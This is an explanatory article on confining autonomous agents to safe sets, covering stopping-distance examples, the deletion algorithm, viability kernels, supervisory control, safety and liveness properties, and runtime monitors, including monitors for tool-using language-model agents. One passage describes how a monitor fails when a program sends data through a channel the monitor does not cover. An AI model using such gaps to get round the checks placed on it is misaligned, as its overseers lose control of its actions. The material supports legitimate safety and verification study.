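# Confining an agent to a safe set of states by restricting its actions

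## What it means to confine an agent to a safe set

Confining an agent to a safe set is a method for preventing disaster by limiting what the agent can do, whatever its goal. An agent is any autonomous system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses what to do next, such as a self-driving car, a program that learns by trial and error, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Its designers work out a set of situations in which it can stay forever without disaster, then remove every choice that might lead out of that set. The mathematics goes back to the control theory of the early 1970s, and computer scientists arrived at much the same objects through work on games and program verification.

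### The car and the cliff

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car heading for a cliff. To keep the car from going over, someone or something has to slow it down long before it reaches the edge, while nothing looks wrong. Most of the subject's vocabulary can be explained with this example.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in. For the car, it consists of two numbers, the distance to the edge and the speed, because whether a car ten metres from a cliff can stop in time depends on how fast it is going. An *action* is a choice the agent can make in a state (brake, coast, accelerate), and a *policy* is the rule by which it chooses. The *history* is the sequence of states and actions so far. The *model* is the mathematical description of what each action can lead to, which for the car is mainly how quickly the brakes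 slow it. The *specification* is the formal statement of which states, or which histories, are acceptable. For now, the car's specification is "The car is not over the edge".

The *safe set* contains all the states that are acceptable under the specification. It is nearly useless as a guide to driving because it includes states from which a crash is unavoidable. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same problem with a robot rolling towards a wall. At speed v, with a maximum deceleration of b, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. By the same formula, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a little over 56 metres from 30 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 20 metres to go therefore satisfies the specification, even though no driver could stop it in time.

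A state inside the safe set is a *doomed state* if no actions can guarantee that the agent stays inside. The *safe region* is the safe set without its doomed states, and it is the largest part of the safe set in which the right actions can keep the agent forever. For a car approaching the edge at speed v, the region consists of the states with at least v²/16 metres of road left. Most systems have no such simple formula, but from 1971 onwards control theorists worked out how to compute the region without one.

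Different fields use conflicting names for these sets. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call the set of acceptable states the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for any part of it that a controller can keep the system inside. Control theorists also call the safe region the viability kernel or the maximal controlled invariant set. In work that treats safety as a game against the environment, it is called the winning region.

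*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five states. A spaceship hovers over ground whose pull gets stronger lower down, and it can either fall or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths. In states 1, 2 and 3 the ship can stay up indefinitely, though in state 3 only one of its three actions will keep it up. In state 4 it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing, and state 5 is the crash. The safe set is therefore {1, 2, 3, 4} and the safe region is {1, 2, 3}.

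### Closure

That an agent *can* stay in a region does not mean that it will. Wang and colleagues call a set control-invariant if some choice of actions keeps the system inside, and forward-invariant under a given controller if that controller actually does so. A careful driver and a reckless one share the same road and the same brakes. Confinement has to work for both of them, and it does so by cutting down the *permitted actions*, the ones left to the agent in each state after the restriction. For this the region must be *closed*, which takes two conditions:

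1. Every permitted action leads back into the region, whatever the environment does within the model.
2. Every state in the region has at least one permitted action.

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) defines the safe states and the allowed actions together, as a set of state-action pairs. Every pair in the set leads to a state that is also in the set, paired with at least one action.

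A rule fails to confine an agent to a region if it permits actions that lead out of it. One such rule is "after each second, still be on the near side of the edge". A driver 46 metres from the edge and moving at 20 metres per second may accelerate under this rule, because the car will still be on the road a second later. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second per second, it then has 24.5 metres left but needs 33 to stop, even though the driver has obeyed the rule at every step so far.

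Now suppose that the agent can arrive in a state with no permitted action. Forbidding everything does not stop a moving car, because doing nothing is also an action and has consequences. Whatever happens next happens outside the restriction. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove separately that their shield cannot deadlock. (A *shield* is a component, computed from a model and a specification, that removes or replaces the unsafe actions of a learning agent.)

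Forbidding more actions is therefore not always safer. Massiani and colleagues show that one can remove actions from a closed restriction without harm as long as every state keeps at least one. If the spaceship's only good action in state 3 is removed, the restriction is no longer closed, because state 3 becomes a dead end and any action that leads there has to be removed too. They also note that the union of two closed restrictions is closed. The union of all closed restrictions is therefore the largest one, which is why it makes sense to speak of *the* safe region.

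Requiring safety whatever the environment does makes the region smaller. If the road may be icy, the brakes could deliver anything between 4 and 8 metres per second per second, so the car at 20 metres per second now needs 50 metres to stop in the worst case. Derajić treats such unknowns as an opponent who can react to the controller's choices but not foresee them. This assumption is cautious because any guarantee that holds against this opponent also holds against a less well-informed one. It also means that a "doomed" state does not always lead to a crash. At 40 metres the car may well stop in time if the road turns out to be dry, but the state lies outside the region because no choice of action guarantees it.

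### Getting there and getting back

Closure does not guarantee that an agent can return to a state it has left. The spaceship in state 3 can hover there forever but can never climb back to states 1 and 2. Similarly, a car that rolls down a one-way ramp onto a wide ledge can stay on the ledge but cannot go back up.

A state is *reachable* if permitted actions can lead to it, and *returnable* if they can lead from it back to a known safe state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) requires every state that an exploring agent visits to be safe, reachable and returnable. The agent does not know at the outset which states are safe. If it checked only the safety of each next state, it could get stuck in a state with no safe action available, so it visits only states from which it already knows a way back.

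When the region is known and closed, an agent can stay safe even if it cannot return to earlier states. The car on the ledge is useless once it is stuck there, but it harms nobody. Reachability matters less for safety than for keeping the shield small. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that one can delete from a finished shield every state the agent will never reach.

### Three ways to write a restriction

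The simplest way to specify a restriction is to list the safe states and require the agent to stay in them. Applying the list means predicting where each action leads, so a model of the environment has to run alongside the agent. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object that this is often infeasible. They prefer to classify the actions available in each state, so that checking an action takes only a lookup.

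Here is part of such a list for the car at 20 metres per second on a dry road. Once per second, the agent chooses to accelerate, coast or brake fully.

| Distance to the edge | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 60 m | accelerate, coast, brake |
| 46 m | coast, brake |
| 30 m | brake |
| 20 m | none (doomed state) |

Someone still has to predict where each action leads, but does so beforehand. Coasting is off the list at 30 metres because it leaves the car with 10 metres of road when it needs 25. Politowicz and colleagues have users list the forbidden actions, not necessarily for every state, and rely on the agent to generalise. That saves a lot of modelling, but it protects only against dangers the users foresee, and the cliff example shows that they must foresee them early.

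A tree is the most general form. Its root is the starting state, each action and each possible response of the environment opens a branch, and each node represents the entire history leading to it. Restricting the agent means pruning the tree. Closure means that every remaining node keeps at least one action, along with all the environment's possible responses to the actions it keeps. Computer scientists also define safety mathematically on trees of this kind.

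A tree of histories grows very quickly. Choosing among three actions each second for twenty seconds produces about 3.5 billion histories, even if the environment contributes nothing. Most of the differences between these histories are irrelevant. A car at 60 metres moving at 20 metres per second has the same possible futures whether it got there by speeding up or slowing down. Merging all the histories that have the same possible futures turns the tree into a graph with one node per state. With 200 positions and 40 speeds, the graph has 8,000 nodes.

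A rule that depends on the past can be expressed as a set of safe states only if the state records the relevant history. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank with a valve that must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. Two histories can end with the same water level and the valve open, yet the controller may close the valve in only one of them, because in the other the valve opened just a second ago. If the state also includes the number of seconds since the last switch, it contains enough information to determine whether the valve may close.

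Alshiekh and colleagues pair each state of the model with a state of a small automaton that keeps track of the specification. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses pairs of state and memory. A finite automaton supplies all the memory needed for any rule that can be written in linear temporal logic (a standard notation for statements about sequences of events) and whose breaches all show up after finitely many steps.

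Some specifications require a different sort of memory. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, consider a limit of 10 per cent on the overall probability of disaster, and show that a risky action can be acceptable or unacceptable in the same state, depending on what the agent chose earlier. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues store the remaining risk budget for this purpose. Any such addition makes the graph bigger, because each item of memory multiplies the number of states.

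### What the restriction leaves open

A restriction specifies what must not happen, while the agent's goal comes from a reward that it learns to maximise or an instruction that it follows. In the driving example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the specification requires the car to keep to its lane and stop at red lights, and the passenger's preference for a quick but smooth ride is left to learning. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) states that rewards are irrelevant to the computation of safe sets. The same safe set can therefore serve drivers with different goals, provided that their vehicles handle the same way.

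Confinement cannot make an agent useful. A car at rest with the handbrake on satisfies both conditions of closure. This is why researchers care whether a restriction is *permissive*, meaning that it removes few actions, and above all whether it is *maximally permissive*, meaning that it removes only the actions it has to. When the specification rules out disaster altogether, safety and permissiveness do not conflict. Heck and colleagues explain that a shield that allows every action sure to keep the agent in the region never blocks an agent that was already behaving safely.

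In practice, the distinction between a restriction and a goal is not always clear. At 30 metres the car has only one permitted action left, so the restriction effectively determines what it does. Politowicz and colleagues deliberately remove the distinction by also forbidding actions that cannot lead to the best result, on the assumption that unsafe actions already earn the lowest reward. This speeds up learning, but it requires the designer to account for safety correctly in the rewards. People use confinement largely to avoid having to do that.

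### The form of the guarantee

Heck and colleagues describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model". The model doesn't have to be accurate, and Alshiekh and colleagues use a coarse one, but it must err on the side of including too much. If the model allows for ice and the road is always dry, the car gives up 25 metres of road that it could have used. The safety guarantee no longer applies if the road freezes and the model leaves out ice. In Alshiekh and colleagues' proof, the agent can violate the specification only after the world has done something that the model excluded. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn their model from data, so they can claim only with high confidence that it contains the truth, and the agent's safety holds with that same confidence.

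No comparable safety margin exists for the specification. A car confined by the rule "the car is not over the edge" can hit a cyclist on the hard shoulder without leaving its region, because the rule leaves out the cyclist. Checking the mathematics will not reveal the omission, since the region is still closed. Every guarantee in this field therefore has the same conditional form: if the agent starts inside the region, the model covers everything that can actually happen, and the specification captures what people meant, then the agent stays in the region, whatever policy it follows.

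## 1971 to 1991: Computing the largest set an agent can be kept in

To compute a safe region without a stopping-distance formula, control theorists work backwards from the place where the system has to end up.

### Working backwards from a target

In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) studied systems that move in discrete steps. At each step the controller chooses an action and then a disturbance shifts the result. They assumed only that the disturbance lies within given limits, and treated nature as an adversary who picks each disturbance after seeing the controller's action. They expected uses in chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry, where the system must be certain to avoid some critical set of states.

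Suppose the system has to be in a target set at the last step. The calculation first shrinks the target to the points from which no disturbance can push the system out. If a cart has to finish at one of the positions 0 to 5, and a gust may push it one place forward, its controller has to aim for positions 0 to 4. The calculation then collects every state from which some action moves the system into the shrunken target. These states become the target for the step before, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the first step.

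So far this only controls where the system ends up. To keep it safe on the way, Bertsekas and Rhodes set a target for every step, a sequence they called a target tube, and at each stage they also discarded the states outside that step's target. The computed sets contain exactly the states from which the controller can keep the system in the tube whatever the disturbances are.

In 1972 Bertsekas extended the work on tubes, which have a last step, to the case in which the system must stay in the same target set forever. The backward calculation then repeats one operation, and after n rounds it has found the states from which a controller can guarantee n safe steps. He also showed that if any control rule can keep the system in the target forever, then so can a rule that depends only on the current state. The calculation yields a collection of such rules, and a designer can choose among them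 on other grounds. For confinement, the collection is the useful part because it shows the designer which actions to leave open.

### The deletion algorithm

When the number of states is finite, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Start with the safe set.
2. Delete every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

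The permitted actions in a surviving state are those whose outcomes all lie in the surviving set. In symbols, let K be the current set and let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows x after action u and disturbance w. One round replaces K with

R(K) = {x in K : there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in K for every disturbance w}.

On a finite set, the procedure must end, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. The last round deletes none, so each remaining state has an action that leads back into the remaining set, which is therefore closed.

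The set that remains when the algorithm stops is also the largest closed region inside the safe set, because the algorithm never deletes a state from any such region. Suppose it did delete states from a closed region C, and consider the first round in which this happened. At the start of that round, the current set would still contain all of C. Each state in C has an action whose outcomes all lie in C, so each would pass the test and be kept, which is a contradiction.

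A simple program checks every state in every round, and with N states it may need N rounds. A faster program starts from each deleted state and looks up which actions could have led there. It handles each possible transition only once, so the work is proportional to the number of transitions. Shields for learning agents rely on the same deletions, which computer scientists call solving a safety game.

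With infinitely many states, the procedure may never finish, and even the limit of all its rounds can be wrong. For example, suppose an agent starts by choosing any whole number n and then crashes after n more steps. It can survive for any given number of steps, so no round deletes the starting state. But it can't survive forever, because n is finite, so the limit wrongly includes that state. The 1972 analysis found that this failure can occur in general and gave conditions that exclude it. For example, the limit is correct if the safe set and the range of controls are closed, bounded sets in Euclidean space, the dynamics are continuous, and the disturbance is added to the result.

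### A cart on a short track

A cart has a position from 0 to 5 and a speed from 0 to 3, which makes 24 states. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, staying between 0 and 3, and then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if it reaches position 6 or beyond. From position 1 and speed 2, written (1, 2), the cart goes to (2, 1) if it brakes and to (3, 2) if it holds its speed.

The safe set contains all 24 states. Round one deletes three of them:

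- From (5, 2), the lowest speed the cart can choose is 1, which takes it to position 6.
- From (4, 3), the lowest speed is 2, which also takes it to position 6.
- From (5, 3), the lowest speed is 2, which takes it to position 7.

The state (3, 3) survives the first round because braking takes the cart to (5, 2), which is still on the track. But the first round deletes (5, 2), and holding speed from (3, 3) leads to position 6, so the second round deletes (3, 3). The only states that lead to (3, 3) are (0, 2) and (0, 3), and the cart can brake from both instead, so the third round deletes nothing and twenty states remain.

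| Speed | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kept | kept | kept | round 2 | round 1 | round 1 |
| 2 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | round 1 |
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |

Checking only the next state fails here, as it did for the car at the cliff. At (2, 2) this check allows the cart to accelerate, because speed 3 takes it to (5, 3), and position 5 is on the track. The cart then crashes on the next step even with full braking. The deletion algorithm forbids accelerating at (2, 2) and leaves two actions: holding speed, which leads to (4, 2), and braking, which leads to (3, 1). Looking three steps ahead would also be enough for this cart, because the deletions stop after two rounds. A faster cart on a longer track requires looking further ahead,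 and the algorithm determines how far.

Now suppose that after each move the environment pushes the cart forward by 0 or 1, and that the cart cannot reverse. A single push can send a cart standing still at position 5 off the end. Round one therefore deletes every state at position 5, along with (4, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 3), and leaves 17 states. A cart standing still at position 4 can then be pushed into a deleted state, so round two deletes that state too. Rounds two to five leave 12, 8, 5 and 2 states. The last two are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and round six deletes both, so the region is empty.

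An empty region means that no restriction on this cart's actions can guarantee its safety, even if it starts at rest at the far end of the track. The cart or the track has to change. If the cart has a parking brake that cancels the push whenever its new speed is 0, the algorithm keeps 17 of the 24 states: all states at speeds 0 and 1, positions 0 to 3 at speed 2, and position 0 at speed 3.

### The viability kernel

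Viability theory, which began in 1976, studies systems in biology, economics and engineering that have to stay within limits. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1991) is the field's standard book. The theory's models are differential inclusions, which resemble differential equations but give a set of possible velocities at each point instead of just one. That set can represent a controller's options or ignorance about what the system will do.

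A set is a viability domain if, from each of its points, at least one possible motion stays inside the set forever. The *viability kernel* of a set K is the largest closed viability domain contained in K, where "closed" means that the domain includes its own boundary. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* allows the kernel to be empty, as it is for the pushed cart.

Viability theorists also define the invariance kernel, the set of starting points from which *every* possible motion stays inside. For the cart without the push, the viability kernel has 20 states and the invariance kernel has none, because a cart that keeps accelerating crashes wherever it starts. If the cart is restricted to its permitted actions, every motion from those 20 states stays on the track, so they form the restricted cart's invariance kernel. The theory's counterpart to the list of permitted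 actions is the regulation map, which gives the motions that remain viable from each point of the viability kernel.

One can compute a kernel in continuous space by dividing time into steps and space into a grid, then deleting grid points as above. *Approximation of the viability kernel* (Saint-Pierre, 1994) developed approximations of this kind. Their weakness is that the grid grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each axis, a cart with a position and a speed needs 10,000 grid points, but a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs a trillion. For a long time grid methods were practical only below about five dimensions, and researchers working on aircraft and robots have since put much of their effort into getting past that limit.

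Bertsekas and Rhodes had already offered a different compromise for linear systems. If the limits on states and controls are flat-sided, the computed sets are too, and a computer can store them exactly as lists of faces. Otherwise one can use ellipsoids, which take far fewer numbers to describe and lead to simple linear control rules. An ellipsoid must fit inside the true set to preserve the guarantee, so the agent loses the part of the set outside the ellipsoid.

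### Supervisors for discrete events

A factory changes state when something happens, such as a machine starting, finishing or breaking down, and the exact timing often doesn't matter. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, built a control theory for such systems. A *supervisor* observes the events so far and disables some of those that could come next, but it cannot make any event happen. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the first responses from Ramadge and Wonham's two fields ranged from indifference to hostility. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal that Ramadge and Wonham tried accepted the paper.

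Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divide events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can disable, and *uncontrollable* ones, which it cannot, such as a breakdown or the loss of a packet in a network. Let L be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, and let K be the set of sequences its designers want to allow, where every beginning of an allowed sequence is also allowed. K is *controllable* if it passes the following test. Take any sequence in K and any uncontrollable event that could come next in L. The longer sequence must still be in K. With Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events, the condition is

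KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

A supervisor that produces exactly the sequences in a nonempty K exists if and only if K meets this condition. The condition is like closure, but applies to histories instead of states. It means the environment cannot turn an allowed history into a forbidden one.

Often the designers' K fails the test because it allows a history after which an uncontrollable event would violate the specification. The designers then want to give up as little of K as they can. The 1987 paper reduces this problem to finding the largest controllable set of sequences within the legal one. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, a companion paper by Wonham and Ramadge, finds that set by starting from the legal sequences and applying one operation repeatedly until the set stops changing. This is the deletion algorithm applied to sequences. It needs at most mn rounds if the system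 has m states and the automaton for the specification has n.

A supervisor that enforces the largest controllable set is *maximally permissive*. Wonham and colleagues point out that a supervisor can often satisfy the specification by disabling every controllable event. To rule out safe but useless behaviour, designers also mark the states in which a task is complete. A supervised system is *non-blocking* if it can still complete a task whatever has happened so far. Removing the states from which no task can be completed may leave other states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. The algorithm therefore alternates between deleting these two kinds of state until there are none left to delete.

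Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Some doors are for the cat and others are for the mouse. The supervisor can shut any door except the cat's door between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to get back to their starting positions, the cat in room 2 and the mouse in room 4.

When the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, no rule has been broken, but the cat can reach the mouse through the door that never shuts, so the supervisor must prevent that position. When the cat is in room 0 and the mouse is in room 3, the supervisor could keep them apart forever by shutting every door they might use, but it could never safely open one again. The mouse's only exit leads to the cat, and the cat's two exits lead to the mouse and to room 1. This position is safe but blocked, so the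 supervisor must prevent it too.

The animals can still reach six joint positions. If the cat leaves room 2 first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat roam the other rooms. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor keeps the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4. No supervisor that meets both requirements can give the animals more freedom.

However, Ramadge and Wonham acknowledge that they assume the desired K is given and do not address how to specify the task. The task for a cat and a mouse can be specified in one sentence, but their mathematics does not help specify a task whose unacceptable outcomes are hard to list.

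### Combining regions

If A and B are closed regions of the same system, their union is closed too. The combined restriction permits the actions that A's restriction permits in states of A, and those that B's restriction permits in states of B. A state in both gets both sets of actions. Every permitted action then leads into A or B, so it stays in the union, and every state in the union has at least one permitted action. The same argument works for any number of regions, so the union of all closed regions inside the safe set is also closed. This union is the region the deletion algorithm finds.

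This argument depends on the agent knowing which state it is in. Suppose it cannot tell state x from state y, and that turning is safe in x and fatal in y. One sound restriction keeps the agent out of y and permits turning, and another lets it into y and forbids turning altogether. The union of the two would permit turning in x and forbid it in y, but the agent cannot follow that rule because it can't tell the states apart. Wonham and colleagues identify this failure of unions as the reason a supervisor that sees only some events may not have a single most permissive version.

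The intersection of two closed restrictions can leave an agent with no permitted action, even when the agent sees everything. Suppose a van is parked at the top of an icy hill. If it sets off, it slides down to a fork, where it cannot stop and has to turn left, towards a fallen tree, or right, towards a flood. A restriction against hitting the tree permits the van to set off and then turn right. A restriction against entering the flood permits it to set off and then turn left. Each restriction is closed, and a van that obeys only one of them avoids that danger forever. But the regions in which the two restrictions keep the van share only the hilltop and the fork, and at the fork the restrictions together permit no action.

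Combining the specifications before computing the region solves this problem. If both the tree and the flood count as unacceptable, the deletion algorithm deletes the fork, and the only remaining action in the car park is to stay there. Neither restriction alone would have kept the van at the top. The region for two combined specifications always lies within the intersection of the two separate regions and can be smaller, as it is here.

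The same problem is milder in supervisory control. If every beginning of an allowed sequence is also allowed, the intersection of two controllable sets is controllable, because after any sequence they share, both sets allow every uncontrollable event that could follow. The model also lets a system rest when the supervisors have disabled all its events, which a van on ice cannot do. However, two non-blocking supervisors can still block each other. Ramadge and Wonham's condition for preventing this is that any unfinished sequence the two sets share must continue into a finished sequence they also share.

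Engineers have a strong reason to keep restrictions separate when this condition holds. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines feed a buffer with three slots and a third machine takes parts from it. The rules concern the buffer and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions, too many for Ramadge and Wonham to print. Four small supervisors working together have exactly the same effect. One of them prevents the buffer from overflowing by letting no more feeding machines start when the number already at work equals the number of empty slots. It has to act before a machine starts because a machine that has started a part may deliver it later.

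The main difficulty with this approach is the number of states. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of states, but each added component multiplies that number. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about ten million states. Separate supervisors can each be designed for their own task without building the full model. But guaranteeing that they never block one another requires examining the whole system, and in general that computation again grows exponentially with the number of components.

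## 1976 to 2005: Safe behaviour as a tree of permitted action sequences

Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors restrict sequences of events. Computer scientists were by then already describing programs by the sequences of steps they can produce, to prove that programs with several processes running at once behave correctly. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties to be proved into two kinds. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, for example that two processes never write to the same file at once. A *liveness property* states that something will eventually happen, for example that every process waiting for the file gets its turn.

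### Cutting the tree at the first bad prefix

If an agent can read a file, send a message or do other work at each step, the tree of all its action sequences branches three ways at every node. Each infinite path from the root is a *run*, and a specification defines a set P of acceptable runs.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a formal definition of safety that fits this picture. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. If σ is a run and σ[i] is its first i steps, the condition is

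if σ is not in P, then there is an i such that σ[i]β is not in P for any infinite continuation β.

Such a beginning is a *bad prefix*, and every other finite sequence is a good one. Anything can count as bad, provided the violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired.

We can draw a safety property P as a tree by cutting each branch at its first bad prefix and removing everything below. The infinite paths that remain are exactly the runs in P, because every run outside P has a bad prefix, while any prefix of a run in P has at least one acceptable continuation, namely the rest of that run.

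Suppose the agent can read a file, work or send a message at each step, but must never send a message after reading a file. The first cut, at the second step, removes "read, send" and leaves eight of the nine two-step sequences. The third step has four more cuts: "read, read, send", "read, work, send", "send, read, send" and "work, read, send". The three sequences that begin with "read, send" are already gone, so 20 of the 27 three-step sequences remain. By the tenth step, 6,144 of 59,049 sequences remain.

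### Two meanings of "closed"

The same procedure fails for the specification "the agent eventually sends a message". The agent can satisfy this specification by sending a message after any finite number of steps. An agent that works forever without sending one violates it, but at every step it could still send one, so its run has no bad prefix and the procedure never cuts that run.

The run of endless work is a *limit* of the acceptable runs, because for any number of steps, some acceptable run matches it for that long. In topology, a set is closed if it contains all its limits. A run stays in the pruned tree whenever each of its prefixes begins some run in P, so the tree contains all the limits of P. The pruned tree therefore contains exactly the runs in P if P is closed, and extra runs otherwise. Alpern and Schneider accordingly identify the safety properties with the closed sets of runs.

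Topological closure does not imply the closure under actions that keeps an agent inside a region, because topological closure depends only on the specification, while closure under actions also depends on the model. The specification "the cart never passes position 5" is topologically closed, because a crash happens at a definite step. A cart at position 3 with speed 3 has not crashed yet but will crash whatever it does. Its history is still not a bad prefix, because the definition accepts any continuation one can write down, including one in which the cart stops instantly.

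### Why pruning cannot secure liveness

Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one for which every finite sequence has an acceptable continuation. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the equivalent condition that the prefixes of acceptable runs include every finite sequence. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes, so the procedure has nothing to cut.

Most tasks, such as "deliver the parcel and never leave the pavement", combine the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the set of runs that survive when P is pruned, and let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. A run in both S and L must be in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence can continue to a run in L. All continuations of a bad prefix of P lie outside S and so in L, and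 a good prefix has a continuation in P.

For the parcel, S requires the robot to stay on the pavement, and L requires it either to deliver the parcel or to leave the pavement. Removing actions can enforce S. It cannot make the robot deliver the parcel, but it can keep delivery possible, which is what Ramadge and Wonham's non-blocking condition requires. Manolios and Trefler recount that Alpern and Schneider later found a way to split an automaton for the whole specification into one for S and one for L. A designer who has the whole automaton can therefore extract the part that removing actions can enforce.

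### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that they can enforce only safety properties, for these reasons:

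1. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the policy must judge each run on its own. A ban on leaking information from variable x to variable y fails this test, because whether y gives x away depends on the values y would have taken in other runs.
2. The monitor does not know what the program will do next, and the program may stop at any moment. It must therefore reject a sequence that breaks the policy now, even if later steps would have made up for it.
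3. Any run that the monitor rejects, it must reject after finitely many steps.

The policy against sending a message after reading a file is one of Schneider's examples. Its pruned tree is infinite, but all that matters about a surviving history is whether the agent has read a file, so the tree merges into an automaton with two states:

| State | Read a file | Send a message | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
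| No file read yet | go to "file read" | stay | stay |
| File read | stay | no transition | stay |

The monitor runs this automaton alongside the program. Before each step, it looks up the transition and halts the program if there is none. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however long the program runs.

In another of Schneider's examples, a seller who has been paid may take no action except delivering the service. A monitor can block any other action, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. A rule that guaranteed delivery would not be a safety property.

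Several monitors can watch the same program and together enforce all their policies. By contrast, the two restrictions on the van on the icy hill each worked alone but left no permitted action at the fork when combined. Halting monitors avoid this problem because they can always stop the program, and every policy they can enforce allows it to stop. Stopping can still do harm, for example when the program is driving a van.

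The guarantee also depends on the automaton's definition of sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition must include them all. If it omits one, a program can leak the file that way while the automaton stays in a permitted state.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can do more than halt a program. Their *edit automata* can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole series is acceptable.

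Under one of their policies, a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. Suppose the program opens an account, changes a balance and then performs the audit. The monitor holds back the first two actions, and when the audit arrives it releases all three in order. If the program never performs an audit, the monitor releases nothing, so the visible run is empty, which the policy accepts. The policy is a liveness property, and a monitor that can only halt the program could not enforce it without also stopping programs that would have performed the audit later. Databases use the same technique when they make a transaction's changes visible only after the transaction is complete.

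Holding actions back works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when it has infinitely many acceptable prefixes, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, as are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open after the start, so the monitor can never safely release anything.

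The technique also requires actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and hold it back until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Delaying an action that depends on the time may also change what the action does. *What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) finds that, for tool-using language-model agents, whose actions are often irreversible, checks made before each action can enforce only safety properties.

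### When the environment also moves

A halting monitor can protect a good prefix only if nothing bad happens after the program stops. Schneider gives the passage of time as an exception. "No user waits forever for the printer" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline turns it into the safety property "no user waits more than 60 seconds". The monitor cannot enforce this deadline because halting the program does not stop the clock. It could enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

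Basin and colleagues (2012) extended Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham had separated controllable from uncontrollable events.

Suppose sending a message takes two steps. The program puts the message in an outbox and cannot take it back, and a mail server sends it when ready. The rule still forbids sending after the program has read a file. If the program puts a message in the outbox and then reads a file, it has not broken the rule yet. Its history is even a good prefix, because the server might never send the message. But the server might also send it, and neither the program nor the monitor can prevent that, so the monitor should have refused to let the program read the file.

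The deletion algorithm catches such cases. Here it removes the combination of having read a file and still having a message in the outbox. After that, a program with a message waiting may do other work but not read a file, and a program that has read a file may not put anything in the outbox.

If there is no environment and the agent can carry out every sequence in the tree, then after any good prefix it has an action that leads to another good prefix. With an environment, an acceptable continuation may exist even though the agent can't ensure that the actual continuation will be acceptable.

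### When nobody can compute the answer

Accounting for the environment requires working out whether other parties' actions, in some order, could lead to a violation. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no algorithm can determine this in general for computer systems in which users share access to files.

In their model, a table records who may do what. It has a row for each subject (a user or a running process) and a column for each object (a file or another subject), and each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, Sam can create a file called Data, which makes him its owner and lets him give Joe the right to read it.

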